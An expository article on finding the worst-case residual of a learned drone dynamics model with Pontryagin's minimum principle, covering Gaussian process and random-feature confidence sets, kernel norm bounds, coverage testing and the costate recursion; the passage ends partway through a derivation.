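# Finding the worst-case behaviour of a learned dynamics model with Pontryagin's minimum principle

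## What a learned residual is and what a worst-case search asks

A dynamics model predicts how a machine will move next from its current motion and what its motors are doing. Engineers often build one by combining equations from physics with a correction, called a residual, that a learning algorithm fits to recorded data. Because the data are limited, many residuals fit them about equally well, and a controller that keeps a drone on course under one may fail to do so under another. A worst-case search examines the residuals that are plausible given the data to find the one that gives a whole trajectory the highest cost. Agudelo-España, Nemmour, Schölkopf and Zhu (2021), in *Shallow Representation is Deep*, carried out this search with Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classical theorem of optimal control. Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that deals with choosing a system's inputs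 over time to minimise a cost.

### A nominal model plus a residual

Agudelo-España and colleagues write the next state of the system as

x⁺ = h(x, u) + f(x, u).

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system now, and x⁺ is the same list one time step later. The input u is whatever the controller can set. The function h is the nominal model, usually taken from physics, and f is the residual, which has to come from data.

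For example, *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The state contains the drone's position, velocity and orientation. The input is a command for the total thrust and for the rate at which the drone should turn about each axis. In the nominal model, thrust accelerates the drone along its own upward axis, gravity pulls it down, and it turns at the commanded rate. This leaves out the effects of the air and any difference between the commanded and actual turning. A neural network supplies the missing acceleration and turning rate, and a numerical integrator uses the corrected equations to predict the next state. Over a short step of length Δt, the missing acceleration adds roughly Δt times its value to the velocity, which gives the form h + f.

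*Temporal Cascading of Planning and Control for Quadrotor MPC* (Reiter, Qin and colleagues, 2025) models the aerodynamic part of the residual as drag along the drone's two horizontal body axes and extra lift along the third. All three forces depend on the drone's velocity and motor speed, through coefficients fitted to real data.

Learning f is a regression problem in which the target for each recorded transition is the measured next state minus the nominal prediction, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. The learned correction can make predictions much more accurate, though not exact. In simulations for *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026), a learned drag term cut the root-mean-square error of the predicted acceleration on test trajectories from 0.603 to 0.173.

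### Closed loop, horizon and trajectory cost

A controller, or policy, is a rule u = π(x) that sets the input from the current state. Together the controller and the system form a closed loop:

x⁺ = h(x, π(x)) + f(x, π(x)).

Running the loop from a starting state x₀ for H steps produces a trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_H. The number H is the horizon. To judge the trajectory, the designer assigns a stage cost c to each step, for a drone perhaps the squared distance from the intended path plus a small charge for thrust, and adds up the stage costs:

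J(f) = c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_H, u_H).

Once the starting state and the controller are fixed, the residual alone determines the trajectory and therefore the cost, so the cost is written here as a function of f. Agudelo-España and colleagues use a simpler setup, where the inputs are a fixed sequence chosen in advance and don't respond when the system drifts. A feedback controller responds to drift, which changes both the states the drone visits and how much a given residual can raise the cost.

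### Missing data and random noise

A prediction can be wrong because the system is random or because the modeller does not know enough about it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty for randomness that no amount of data removes and epistemic uncertainty for ignorance that more data can reduce. Gusts that change from moment to moment cause aleatoric uncertainty, while an unknown drag coefficient is epistemic because it has one value, which further flights would narrow down. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) counts sensor measurement noise as irreducible too.

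Noise and ignorance also act differently over time. Noise is drawn afresh at each instant, so its effects partly cancel. A wrong drag coefficient affects every instant in the same way, and Sale and colleagues describe the result as a systematic bias that compounds.

A learned residual tends to be least reliable where training data is sparse. In *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026), a network learned how the air blown down by one quadrotor affects another below it. It predicted angular acceleration well on familiar flights and at a vertical separation of 0.2 metres. At 0.5 metres, slightly outside its training data, a simpler physical model on its own did slightly better.

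Agudelo-España and colleagues assume measurements of the form y = h(x) + f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise. In their model, each choice of the unknown parameters gives a deterministic f. A worst-case search over residuals varies f and leaves out ε, so it covers only our ignorance of f.

The line between ignorance and noise depends partly on how the modeller sets up the problem. Sale and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that a person releases by hand. Uncertainty about its starting angle is ignorance if the modeller treats the angle as one fixed quantity that a better sensor would reveal, and noise if the modeller treats it as varying from release to release. More seriously, extra data help only within the chosen family of functions. If no member of the family can reproduce the true drag, the plausible set omits the true residual, and a search of that set may miss what the real drone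 would do.

### Why an accurate step can still give a bad trajectory

Learning algorithms usually score a dynamics model one step at a time, whereas J depends on the whole trajectory. If the learned model f̂ and the real drone, with dynamics f, start from the same state x₀, then after one step they differ by the one-step error f(x₀, u₀) − f̂(x₀, u₀). The drone continues from its true state x₁, while the model predicts the next step from its own estimate x̂₁. The gap after two steps therefore contains the first error, carried forward through the dynamics, plus a new one-step error made at a state the drone never occupied. In a closed loop the inputs also differ, because π(x̂₁) is generally not π(x₁). Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, write out this recursion for learned quadrotor models and point out that a residual correction can improve each step, but errors still carry forward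 from one step to the next.

The pattern of a model's errors can greatly change how far its predictions drift. Suppose a drone moves along a line with no feedback, in time steps of 0.05 seconds, and the learned acceleration is always wrong by 0.1 m/s², in one direction or the other. Each step then shifts the predicted velocity by 0.005 m/s, and a test of one-step accuracy gives the same score whichever signs the errors have. After 40 steps, or two seconds, the predicted position is 19.5 centimetres off if the error keeps the same sign, but only half a centimetre off if the sign flips at every step.

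How much errors build up also depends on the system. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that errors level off in stable linear systems and grow sharply near instability.

Tests under feedback show a similar gap between fit and performance. Sun (2026), in *Pre-Solve Horizon Sampling of Frozen Acceleration Residuals for Quadrotor NMPC*, trained a residual network on a simulated quadrotor in still air, froze it, and used it in a controller that plans ahead with the model. External forces then disturbed the quadrotor. Across 220 conditions, the residual lowered the average position error by 4.38 or 7.77 per cent, depending on how the controller sampled the network. But tracking got worse in all 55 hover conditions with either sampling rule, which a designer who looked only at the average would have missed. The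 training data included no external forces, so the experiment does not isolate errors in the residual.

A model can also be inaccurate without making the controller worse. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (Malikopoulos, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, inputs computed from an inaccurate model are exactly optimal for the real system if the real state is measured during operation. The size of a model error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, and checking a controller requires evaluating the trajectory cost itself.

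### The worst-case problem

Let F stand for the plausible set, meaning all residuals that the data and the stated assumptions do not rule out. The worst-case problem is to find

U = max J(f) over all f in F,

while the starting state, the horizon and the controller stay fixed. The controller stays fixed because the question is about that controller. Designing a new one to do as well as possible against the worst residual is a further problem, which belongs to robust control.

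*Learning Random Feature Dynamics for Uncertainty Quantification* (2022), the conference paper that followed the 2021 preprint, states the problem in terms of the residual's values along the trajectory. At each step the value must lie in a confidence band, an interval around the learned estimate that is narrower where the data are more informative. Maximising the cost over these values gives the worst-case cost U, and minimising it gives the best-case cost L. The true cost lies between L and U as long as the bands contain the true residual.

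Agudelo-España and colleagues suggest using U to stress-test a system or to certify a controller. A stress test only has to find one plausible residual that wrecks the flight, even if a worse one exists. Certifying a controller requires the true maximum cost or a proven upper bound on it. The true maximum is hard to find because each state passes through a nonlinear function to produce the next, so J can have many separate peaks over F, and a search may stop at one of the lower ones.

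### The residual as an opponent's input

The problem is easier to handle if we imagine an adversary who picks the residual to drive up the cost. In an ordinary optimal control problem, as Xiaojin Zhu (2018) describes it in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, someone chooses inputs from an allowed set at each step to minimise a running cost plus a final cost, subject to known dynamics. That person need not be the system's owner. Zhu's examples include an attacker who corrupts a learning algorithm's training data. In that case, the algorithm is the system and the corrupted examples are the inputs.

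Agudelo-España and colleagues treat the dynamics of a learned model as one player in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. That player's control input is the unknown parameters w of the residual, so checking the model has the same mathematical form as controlling a machine.

| | Ordinary optimal control | Worst-case search |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The designer | The adversary |
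| What they choose at each step | The input u | The residual's parameters w |
| Allowed choices | The limits of the motors | The plausible set |
| What stays fixed | The dynamics | The nominal model and the controller |
| Aim | The lowest J | The highest J, or equally the lowest −J |

This view helps because optimal control accounts for delayed effects. An adversary who chose the most harmful residual at each step in isolation could miss a better plan, such as a small early push that brings the drone to a speed at which later errors do far more damage.

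*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a disturbance and a control policy against each other inside a learned model. Its exact guarantees hold only to the extent that training solves this game. Fixing the controller leaves only the disturbance to optimise, which is simpler, but an imperfect solution weakens the conclusion in the same way.

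Even with only ten choices at each of 40 steps, the adversary would have 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try one by one. Pontryagin's principle instead gives conditions that any worst trajectory must satisfy. The states must follow the dynamics. The costate, a companion sequence that measures how sensitive the remaining cost is to a small change in the current state, must follow an equation that runs backwards from the final time. At each step, the adversary's choice must minimise the Hamiltonian, which combines the cost at that step with the effect on later costs. Both costs enter with a minus sign because the adversary wants them to be high. The conditions split the search over whole sequences into H smaller searches, one per step, linked by the costate.

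These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a residual that meets them is only a candidate for the worst case. Agudelo-España and colleagues applied the conditions to residuals built from random features, a type of model that is linear in its unknown parameters. Because of this linearity, each of the small searches can be solved with an exact formula.

A full worst-case analysis proceeds in this order:

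1. Build the plausible set from the data and from explicit assumptions about the residual.
2. Derive the conditions that Pontryagin's principle places on the costliest choice from that set.
3. Search for a residual that meets them, by repeatedly simulating the trajectory forwards, computing the costates backwards and updating the residual.
4. Check the result. Simulate the system again with the residual that the search returned, confirm that it belongs to the plausible set, and compare its cost with those from other starting guesses and from residuals drawn at random.
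5. Interpret the cost as that of a bad case the data do not rule out, and treat it as a limit on all cases only if a separate proof supplies an upper bound.

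## Building the set of plausible residuals

Write z = (x, u) for the state and input together. As before, the regression target for each recorded transition is the measured next state minus the nominal prediction h(z), which gives

r = f(z) + ε,

a noisy measurement of the residual at z. If the nominal model predicts that a drone will be flying at 10.00 m/s one step later and the sensors report 9.97 m/s, the measured residual in that velocity is −0.03 m/s. A state has several components, and Agudelo-España and colleagues fit a separate model to each, so from here on f stands for a single component.

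A regression method then estimates f at unmeasured inputs and gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The plausible set comes from that uncertainty. Agudelo-España and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, which they approximate with random features.

### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the values of f at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a function called the kernel, k(z, z′), gives the covariance between the values at z and z′. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel,

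k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ determines how far the influence of a measurement reaches.

Suppose there are n measurements, stacked in a vector r, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation λ. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, and let k(z) be the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input z. Before any data, the process has mean zero. Conditioning on the data gives a new mean and variance at z:

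μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ r

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(z).

With a single measurement r = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the mean at the measured input is 0.495 and the standard deviation is 0.10. One length scale away, they are 0.30 and 0.80. Three length scales away, they are 0.01 and 1.00, almost exactly their values before any data. The formula for σ does not contain the measured value r, so a surprising measurement changes the estimate μ without increasing the uncertainty.

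### Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces

A function could pass close to every measurement and still do anything in between. Any guarantee about f therefore needs an assumption about how wild f can be, and the usual one refers to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains all weighted sums of kernels centred at different inputs,

g(z) = α₁k(z, z₁) + … + α_q k(z, z_q),

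together with the limits of such sums. The squared norm ‖g‖² of a sum is the total of αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i and j. Every function in the space satisfies

|g(z)| ≤ ‖g‖ √k(z, z)

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ ‖g‖ √(k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′)).

A bound B on the norm limits both how large a function can be and how quickly it can change. With the Gaussian kernel, the function never exceeds B in magnitude and changes by at most about B/10 between inputs a tenth of a length scale apart.

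### Random Fourier features

Exact Gaussian process regression takes a number of operations proportional to n³, which is slow for long flight logs. Random Fourier features replace the kernel with m randomly chosen cosine waves:

φᵢ(z) = √(2/m) cos(aᵢᵀz + bᵢ), for i = 1, …, m.

For the Gaussian kernel, the engineer draws every coordinate of aᵢ from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ and every offset bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2π, then keeps them fixed. The product of two cosines equals half the cosine of the difference of their arguments plus half the cosine of the sum. The sum term averages to zero over the random offsets, and the difference term averages to exactly k(z, z′) over the random aᵢ. So φ(z)ᵀφ(z′) is close to k(z, z′) when m is large.

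The residual then becomes a weighted sum of known features, f(z) = wᵀφ(z), and only the weights w are unknown. If each weight has a standard Gaussian distribution before any data, the distribution after the data is also Gaussian. Its mean and covariance are

ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ + λ²I)⁻¹ Φᵀr

Σ = λ² (ΦᵀΦ + λ²I)⁻¹,

where Φ has one row of features per measurement. The prediction at z has mean μ(z) = ŵᵀφ(z) and variance σ²(z) = φ(z)ᵀΣφ(z). The cost grows as m³ + nm², far below n³ when there are many more measurements than features, and new flights can update the fit without starting again.

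### From an ellipsoid of weights to a confidence band

The plausible set is an ellipsoid of weights around the fitted ones:

W = { w : (w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − ŵ) ≤ β² }.

Σ determines the shape of the set of plausible residuals, and β determines its size. The set is longer in directions where the data leave more uncertainty.

At every input z, the residuals in this set fill exactly the confidence band |f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z). To see this, write the deviation from the mean as a product of two vectors:

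(w − ŵ)ᵀφ(z) = [Σ^(−1/2)(w − ŵ)]ᵀ [Σ^(1/2)φ(z)].

The left-hand vector has length at most β because w lies in the ellipsoid, and the right-hand vector has length σ(z). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of such a product never exceeds the product of the lengths, so the deviation is at most βσ(z). The weights

w = ŵ + βΣφ(z)/σ(z)

lie on the surface of the ellipsoid and reach the top of the band. A minus sign in place of the plus gives the bottom, and the weights on the line between the two give every value in between.

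An example with two simple features instead of random ones can be checked by hand. Let f(v) = w₁ + w₂v, where v is velocity, positive forwards and negative backwards. Suppose the only measurement is r = 0.5 at v = 1, and λ = 0.1. The fitted weights are both 0.249. With β = 2, the band runs from 0.30 to 0.70 at v = 1 and from −2.83 to 2.83 at v = −1. The measurement nearly fixes the sum w₁ + w₂ but does not constrain the difference w₁ − w₂, so the ellipsoid is about fourteen times as long in one direction as in the other.

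The weights that reach the top of the band at v = −1 are roughly (1.66, −1.17). At v = 1 they predict 0.50, the middle of the band. No weights in the ellipsoid reach the top at both velocities, so an adversary who may change the weights at every step has more freedom than one who must keep them fixed.

### What the guarantee needs

The band holds with a stated probability under conditions that Agudelo-España and colleagues take from earlier work on Gaussian processes. The function f must belong to the RKHS of a known kernel, and the engineer must know an upper bound B on its norm in that space. The noise ε must be sub-Gaussian with parameter λ. This means that, given the earlier measurements, the average of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²λ²/2) for every number s, so large errors are rare. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and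 colleagues (2025) make the same assumptions and note that the noise condition covers both zero-mean noise between −λ and λ and independent Gaussian noise.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true residual lies within βσ(z) of μ(z) at all inputs z and for any number of measurements, where

β = B + 4λ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

The information capacity γ measures how much a given number of measurements could reveal about f. It depends on the kernel and grows with the number of measurements.

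The guarantee has to cover all inputs at once because the drone's path depends on f. If the band were reliable only at inputs chosen in advance, the residual could push the drone to a state where the band fails. The theorem applies to exact Gaussian processes, which random features only approximate, so Agudelo-España and colleagues treat the reachable sets from their model as approximate too.

### Choosing the size

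The theoretical β always exceeds B because the formula adds a positive term to B. For example, β is about 7.0 when B = 5, λ = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.05. Agudelo-España and colleagues (2022) set β = 2 instead because they considered the theoretical value conservative. This is below the theoretical value for any residual whose norm bound B is 2 or more.

In their 2021 preprint, Agudelo-España and colleagues chose the size differently. If the model of the weights is right, (w − ŵ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − ŵ) follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight, so they set β² to a quantile of that distribution, without fixing the confidence level. They kept 100 weights after compressing 1,000 features. For 100 weights, the 95 per cent quantile is 124.3, which gives a radius of √124.3 ≈ 11.1.

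| Size | What it protects against | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical β | Any residual with norm up to B, at all inputs at once, with probability 1 − δ | The right kernel, a valid B and sub-Gaussian noise |
| Chi-squared radius, 11.1 for 100 weights at 95% | Errors in all the weights together, and so errors at all inputs at once | Gaussian weights and noise, and a residual the features can represent |
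| β = 2 | An error at one input chosen in advance, with about 95% probability | The same as the chi-squared radius |

The gap between 2 and 11.1 comes from the number of dimensions. A Gaussian vector with 100 components typically lies about ten standard deviations from its centre, so the probability that the true weights fall inside the ellipsoid of radius 2 is below 10⁻⁵⁰. This matters less than it seems to, because many errors in the weights barely affect the prediction at the states a drone visits. In the published simulations, the true cost stayed between the computed best and worst cases even with β = 2. For a list of 40 inputs fixed in advance, β ≈ 3.2 is enough to cover all of them with 95 per cent probability.

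The choice among these values depends on the purpose. A stress test can start with a small β, since a failure inside a small ellipsoid is strong evidence of a problem. A designer who wants reassurance needs a larger β, and can repeat the search at several values to find where the cost becomes unacceptable.

### Tighter kernel bounds

Recent work replaces the general formula for β with a value that depends on the measurements. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, assume a limit on the noise but nothing about its distribution. Their result takes a simple form for a feature model. Suppose that ‖w‖ ≤ B and that the noise in each of the n measurements is at most η in size. Then, for any positive λ,

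‖w‖² + ‖r − Φw‖²/λ² ≤ B² + nη²/λ².

Completing the square in w turns this inequality into the ellipsoid W, with

β² = B² + nη²/λ² − rᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹r and K = ΦΦᵀ.

The subtracted term is large when the measurements are hard to explain with small weights and little noise, and this makes the ellipsoid smaller. In the two-weight example, B = 2 and η = 0.1 give β ≈ 2.2. In this version, the true weights are certain to be in the ellipsoid if the two limits hold.

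Here λ is a tuning parameter rather than the noise level, and every value yields a valid set. If λ stays equal to η, the term nη²/λ² grows with the number of measurements and β can become large. Increasing λ reduces β but increases Σ. Lahr and colleagues prove that adjusting one such parameter for each limit on the noise gives the tightest possible bound at any chosen input.

The bound was tested on the residual acceleration of a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, in wind that could be eight times as strong horizontally as vertically. With 100 measurements, the best bound that ignored the wind's direction exceeded the optimum by 0.22 on average, as a fraction of the bound available before any data. An older closed formula exceeded it by 0.70. With 1,000 measurements, an exact solver needed 303 seconds on average, while a gradient method stopped after 5.1 seconds with an average excess of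 0.15.

Assuming only a limit on the noise also has a drawback when data are plentiful. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) limits the sum of the squared noise values and compares the resulting deterministic band with a standard probabilistic one at 99 per cent confidence. The deterministic band was much narrower with few measurements, but it stopped improving with many, while the probabilistic band kept shrinking because independent errors cancel. That shrinkage is misleading if the errors are not independent, as when a steady wind blows throughout a test flight.

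*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilistic approach but allows other kinds of noise, including correlated sub-Gaussian noise and noise with only a known limit on its variance. The width of the band has two parts, one due to unexplored inputs, which scales with B, and one due to noise. When only the variance limit is known, the noise part grows with the square root of 1/δ, so a failure probability 100 times smaller makes it ten times wider. For sub-Gaussian noise it grows far more slowly, with the square root of a logarithm. The total width is no longer a fixed multiple of σ(z), so the band doesn't match a single ellipsoid of weights. A search would have to use the band directly or enlarge the ellipsoid to cover it.

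### Estimating the norm bound from data

All these kernel bounds need B, which can't be determined from a finite set of measurements without further assumptions. The smallest norm of any function in the RKHS that passes through a set of noise-free measurements is √(rᵀK⁻¹r). The true residual's norm is at least this large, and may be much larger if the residual wiggles between the measured inputs. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem of finding an upper bound on the norm "largely unsolved".

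The norm of the fitted mean is too optimistic a choice of B for safety, as *PACSBO* (2024) points out. *PACSBO* instead predicts the true norm with a neural network trained on random functions whose norms are known. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a norm estimate with statistical guarantees and uses it to tune a controller on a real inverted pendulum.

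Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm by extrapolation instead. They sample the function on finer and finer grids, compute the smallest norm consistent with the samples on each grid, and fit a curve to the results. For sufficiently smooth functions, theory gives the form of the curve, and the curve's limit at zero grid spacing estimates the true norm. A second algorithm estimates an upper bound by adding up the increases expected as the grid is refined further.

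Both estimates were accurate on functions with known norms. For a sine wave under one kernel, the true norm was 21.192, the direct estimate 21.190 and the estimated upper bound 21.288. The estimated upper bound is not guaranteed to hold, though. For the same sine wave under a rougher kernel, it was 4.49873, just below the true norm of 4.49880. The method also requires noise-free samples on a dense grid, which limits it to a few input dimensions, and it does not yet cover the Gaussian kernel. A drone's state and input together have more than ten components, and its flight data are noisy, so for now its designer must assume a value of B.

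The 2025 survey also describes a bound that doesn't use the RKHS norm and instead treats the unknown function as a random draw from the Gaussian process. This is not a weaker version of the norm assumption, because, as Prajapat and colleagues note, a function drawn from a Gaussian process lies outside the corresponding RKHS with probability one. To use this bound, the engineer has to believe that the prior distribution describes the real residual.

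### Lipschitz bounds, neural networks and ensembles

A Lipschitz constant C limits how fast a function can change: |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ C‖z − z′‖. If the noise is at most η, each measurement rᵢ at zᵢ confines f(z) to the interval rᵢ ± (η + C‖z − zᵢ‖), and the plausible values at z are those in all of these intervals. With C = 0.5, η = 0.1 and a single measurement two units away, the interval is rᵢ ± 1.1. The method needs no kernel and allows functions with kinks, and engineers can often relate C to physics. But the intervals widen quickly in high dimensions because most inputs are far from any measurement. The data also give only a lower bound on C, because the function may be steeper where nobody has measured.

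*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. The network combines ordinary layers of limited steepness with splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), and its error bound grows with the distance to the nearest training data. In an earlier version of the method, errors exceeded the bounds at rates of up to 8.2 per cent, and the new version removed those violations. In a simulation of several agents under safety control, it lowered the average collision rate from 1.8 to 1.1 per cent. The bound is valid only if the assumed Lipschitz constant of the true function is large enough.

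An ensemble requires the least new theory. The engineer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) trained five networks on 300 samples from a simulated inverted pendulum and used a band of three standard deviations around their average prediction. They then computed the starting states from which a controller could keep the pendulum within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds, whatever the model error within the band. All of these states were safe under the true dynamics, whereas the set computed from the average alone included some unsafe states.

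Their comparison also shows why the width should vary with the state. Conformal prediction, which sets the width from errors on held-out samples, gave one width for all states, and it was so wide that no starting state counted as safe. The ensemble did better because its band was narrow where the networks agreed, but networks can agree and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues concede that the ensemble's spread may not match the real errors, and Ataei and colleagues add that it need not grow with distance from the data.

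These alternatives give an interval at each input instead of an ellipsoid of weights. A worst-case search can still use them by letting the adversary pick a position within the interval, but the costate equation must then include the derivatives of the interval's endpoints with respect to the state. For kernels and random features, the derivative of wᵀφ(z) already captures how the residual changes with the state.

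### How a plausible set can fail

A wrong kernel can make the band too narrow, and this does not show in σ, which depends on where the measurements are and not on their values. If the length scale is too long, the band is too narrow between measurements, where the true residual still varies. The points where the true residual falls outside the band then tend to cluster, for example in one range of speeds. Dry friction causes a more basic problem because its force jumps when the direction of motion reverses, and the RKHS of a smooth kernel contains no functions with jumps.

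Wenzel and colleagues describe how, if f lies outside the RKHS, the smallest RKHS norm among functions that fit the measurements grows without limit as the measurements become denser. This growth can help detect that f is outside the RKHS, but it is a clear sign only when the measurements are accurate, because noise has a similar effect by forcing the fitted function to bend to match every error.

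Far from the data, the mean of a Gaussian process with the Gaussian kernel returns to zero and σ returns to its prior value of 1, so the band becomes ±β regardless of the true dynamics. Drag grows with speed, so at high enough speeds it will leave a band of fixed width. This is more likely to matter in a worst-case search, because the adversary gains most where the band is wide and will steer the drone there if it can. If σ(z) is close to √k(z, z) along the returned trajectory, the result depends on the prior assumptions and hardly at all on the flight data.

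Feature models can fail in the opposite way, with a band that stays narrow far from the data. A model with m features has only m unknown weights, and enough measurements can determine all of them. Because cosine features extend over the whole input space, the band then becomes narrow everywhere. Ataei and colleagues mention this weakness in a neural network whose last layer uses random Fourier features, where the uncertainty may shrink to zero as data accumulate.

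Compressing the features also removes uncertainty. Agudelo-España and colleagues reduce 1,000 features to 100 with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of features that vary most across the training inputs. The data constrain the discarded combinations least, so in the full model these keep nearly all of their initial uncertainty. Discarding them sets that uncertainty to zero.

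The two-weight example shows how severe this can be. Its single measurement, at v = 1, constrains only the sum of the weights, so compression to one feature keeps the sum and drops the difference. At v = −1 the prediction depends only on the difference, so the band there shrinks from ±2.83 to exactly zero, and the compressed model predicts a residual of 0 with complete certainty.

Engineers can check for this by comparing the length of the feature vector before and after compression. If P is the projection, the variance lost at z is at most ‖φ(z)‖² − ‖Pφ(z)‖². A large difference along the worst-case trajectory means the compressed band is too narrow there, so the full model should supply σ(z) instead.

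### Testing coverage on held-out trajectories

A coverage test counts how often new measurements fall inside the band. The engineer sets aside whole flights for this test before fitting the model. Setting aside single time steps would make the test too easy, because the steps just before and after each one would remain in the training data.

For every step of a held-out flight, the engineer subtracts the nominal prediction to get r and checks whether

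|r − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) + 4λ.

The last term allows for measurement noise. If the noise is Gaussian, only about one 40-step flight in 400 will have a step where noise alone exceeds 4λ. The allowance can also hide real misses smaller than the noise, so more accurate sensors make the test more demanding.

The engineer should report the share of flights that stay inside the band at every step and in every component of the state, since a single miss can change the rest of the trajectory. Errors at neighbouring steps are correlated, so 59 flights of 40 steps count as 59 independent trials, not 2,360. If all 59 stay inside the band, the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of flights under the same conditions would too. A very wide band would also pass this test, so the report should include the band's average width.

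When a test fails, the engineer can sort the misses by speed, component and size of σ(z) to find the likely cause. Misses spread evenly over all conditions suggest that β is too small or that λ understates the noise. If the misses are concentrated where σ(z) is small, the kernel may be wrong or variance may have been lost in the features.

The engineer can also use held-out flights to set β. For each of 59 flights, the engineer finds the smallest β that would keep the whole flight inside the band, then sorts the 59 values in ascending order and sets β to the 57th. A further flight under the same conditions then stays inside the band with probability at least 95 per cent. Checking this choice requires new flights.

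Ordinary held-out flights give little evidence about the inputs an adversary would seek out. A harder test is to hold out a whole region, for instance every flight faster than 12 m/s, fit the model to the slower flights, and check the band on the fast ones. If the band doesn't cover the residuals there, the engineer has little reason to trust a worst-case trajectory that goes beyond the recorded speeds, and needs either faster training flights or a physical limit on the residual at high speed.

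## Deriving the conditions a worst-case residual must satisfy

A per-step adversary may pick new residual weights at every time step, as long as they are plausible given the data. A state with d components needs d weight vectors, which form the rows of the matrix W_t at step t. Row j must lie in the ellipsoid of plausible weights with centre ŵ_j, shape Σ and radius β. For simplicity, all components share the same features φ and shape Σ.

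Substituting the controller's rule u = π(x) into the model gives the closed loop

x_{t+1} = h_π(x_t) + W_t φ_π(x_t),

where h_π(x) = h(x, π(x)) and φ_π(x) = φ(x, π(x)). The stage cost likewise becomes c_π(x) = c(x, π(x)). The adversary looks for the weights W₀, …, W_{H−1} that give the highest total cost J, or equally the lowest −J.

### The costate recursion

Let V_t(x) be the total cost of steps t to H if the system is in state x at step t and the adversary's choices from then on stay as they are. It equals the current stage cost plus the remaining cost from the next state:

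V_t(x) = c_π(x) + V_{t+1}(h_π(x) + W_t φ_π(x)).

The costate is minus the gradient of this remaining cost along the trajectory, p_t = −∇V_t(x_t). If one of its components is negative, a small increase in that component of the state would raise the remaining cost. Differentiating V_t with the chain rule gives a recursion that starts at the last step and runs backwards:

p_H = −∇c_π(x_H)

p_t = −∇c_π(x_t) + A_tᵀ p_{t+1}.

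Here A_t is the Jacobian of the closed loop, the matrix of partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one:

A_t = ∂h/∂x + W_t ∂φ/∂x + (∂h/∂u + W_t ∂φ/∂u) ∂π/∂x.

The last term describes the controller's reaction. A change in the state changes the input, which changes the next state. The gradient of the stage cost, ∇c_π = ∂c/∂x + (∂π/∂x)ᵀ ∂c/∂u, also includes this reaction. If the inputs are a fixed sequence, as Agudelo-España and colleagues assume, ∂π/∂x is zero and both reaction terms disappear.

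Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma (2026), in *The maximum principle for discrete-time control systems and applications to dynamic games*, also write the costate as an explicit sum. In the notation used here, it is

p_t = −∇c_π(x_t) − A_tᵀ ∇c_π(x_{t+1}) − A_tᵀ A_{t+1}ᵀ ∇c_π(x_{t+2}) − …

Each later stage cost contributes its gradient, carried back through the Jacobians of the steps in between.

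Leaving out the controller's derivative, ∂π/∂x, can reverse the sign of the costate. Suppose x is a drone's velocity error, the model is x⁺ = x + u + f, and the controller overcorrects with u = −1.5x. The residual f can be anything between −b and b, the error starts at zero, and the cost is the squared error after ten steps. The correct Jacobian is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the costate changes sign at every step and the worst residual alternates between b and −b, which makes the final error almost 2b. Without ∂π/∂x, the Jacobian would be 1 and the costate would keep the same sign. The search would then choose a residual that stays at b or −b, for which the final error is only about 0.67b and the cost is about a ninth of the true worst case.

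Some textbook versions of the recursion do omit this derivative, for a reason that does not apply here. The terms containing ∂π/∂x add up to

(∂π/∂x)ᵀ [ −∂c/∂u + (∂h/∂u + W_t ∂φ/∂u)ᵀ p_{t+1} ].

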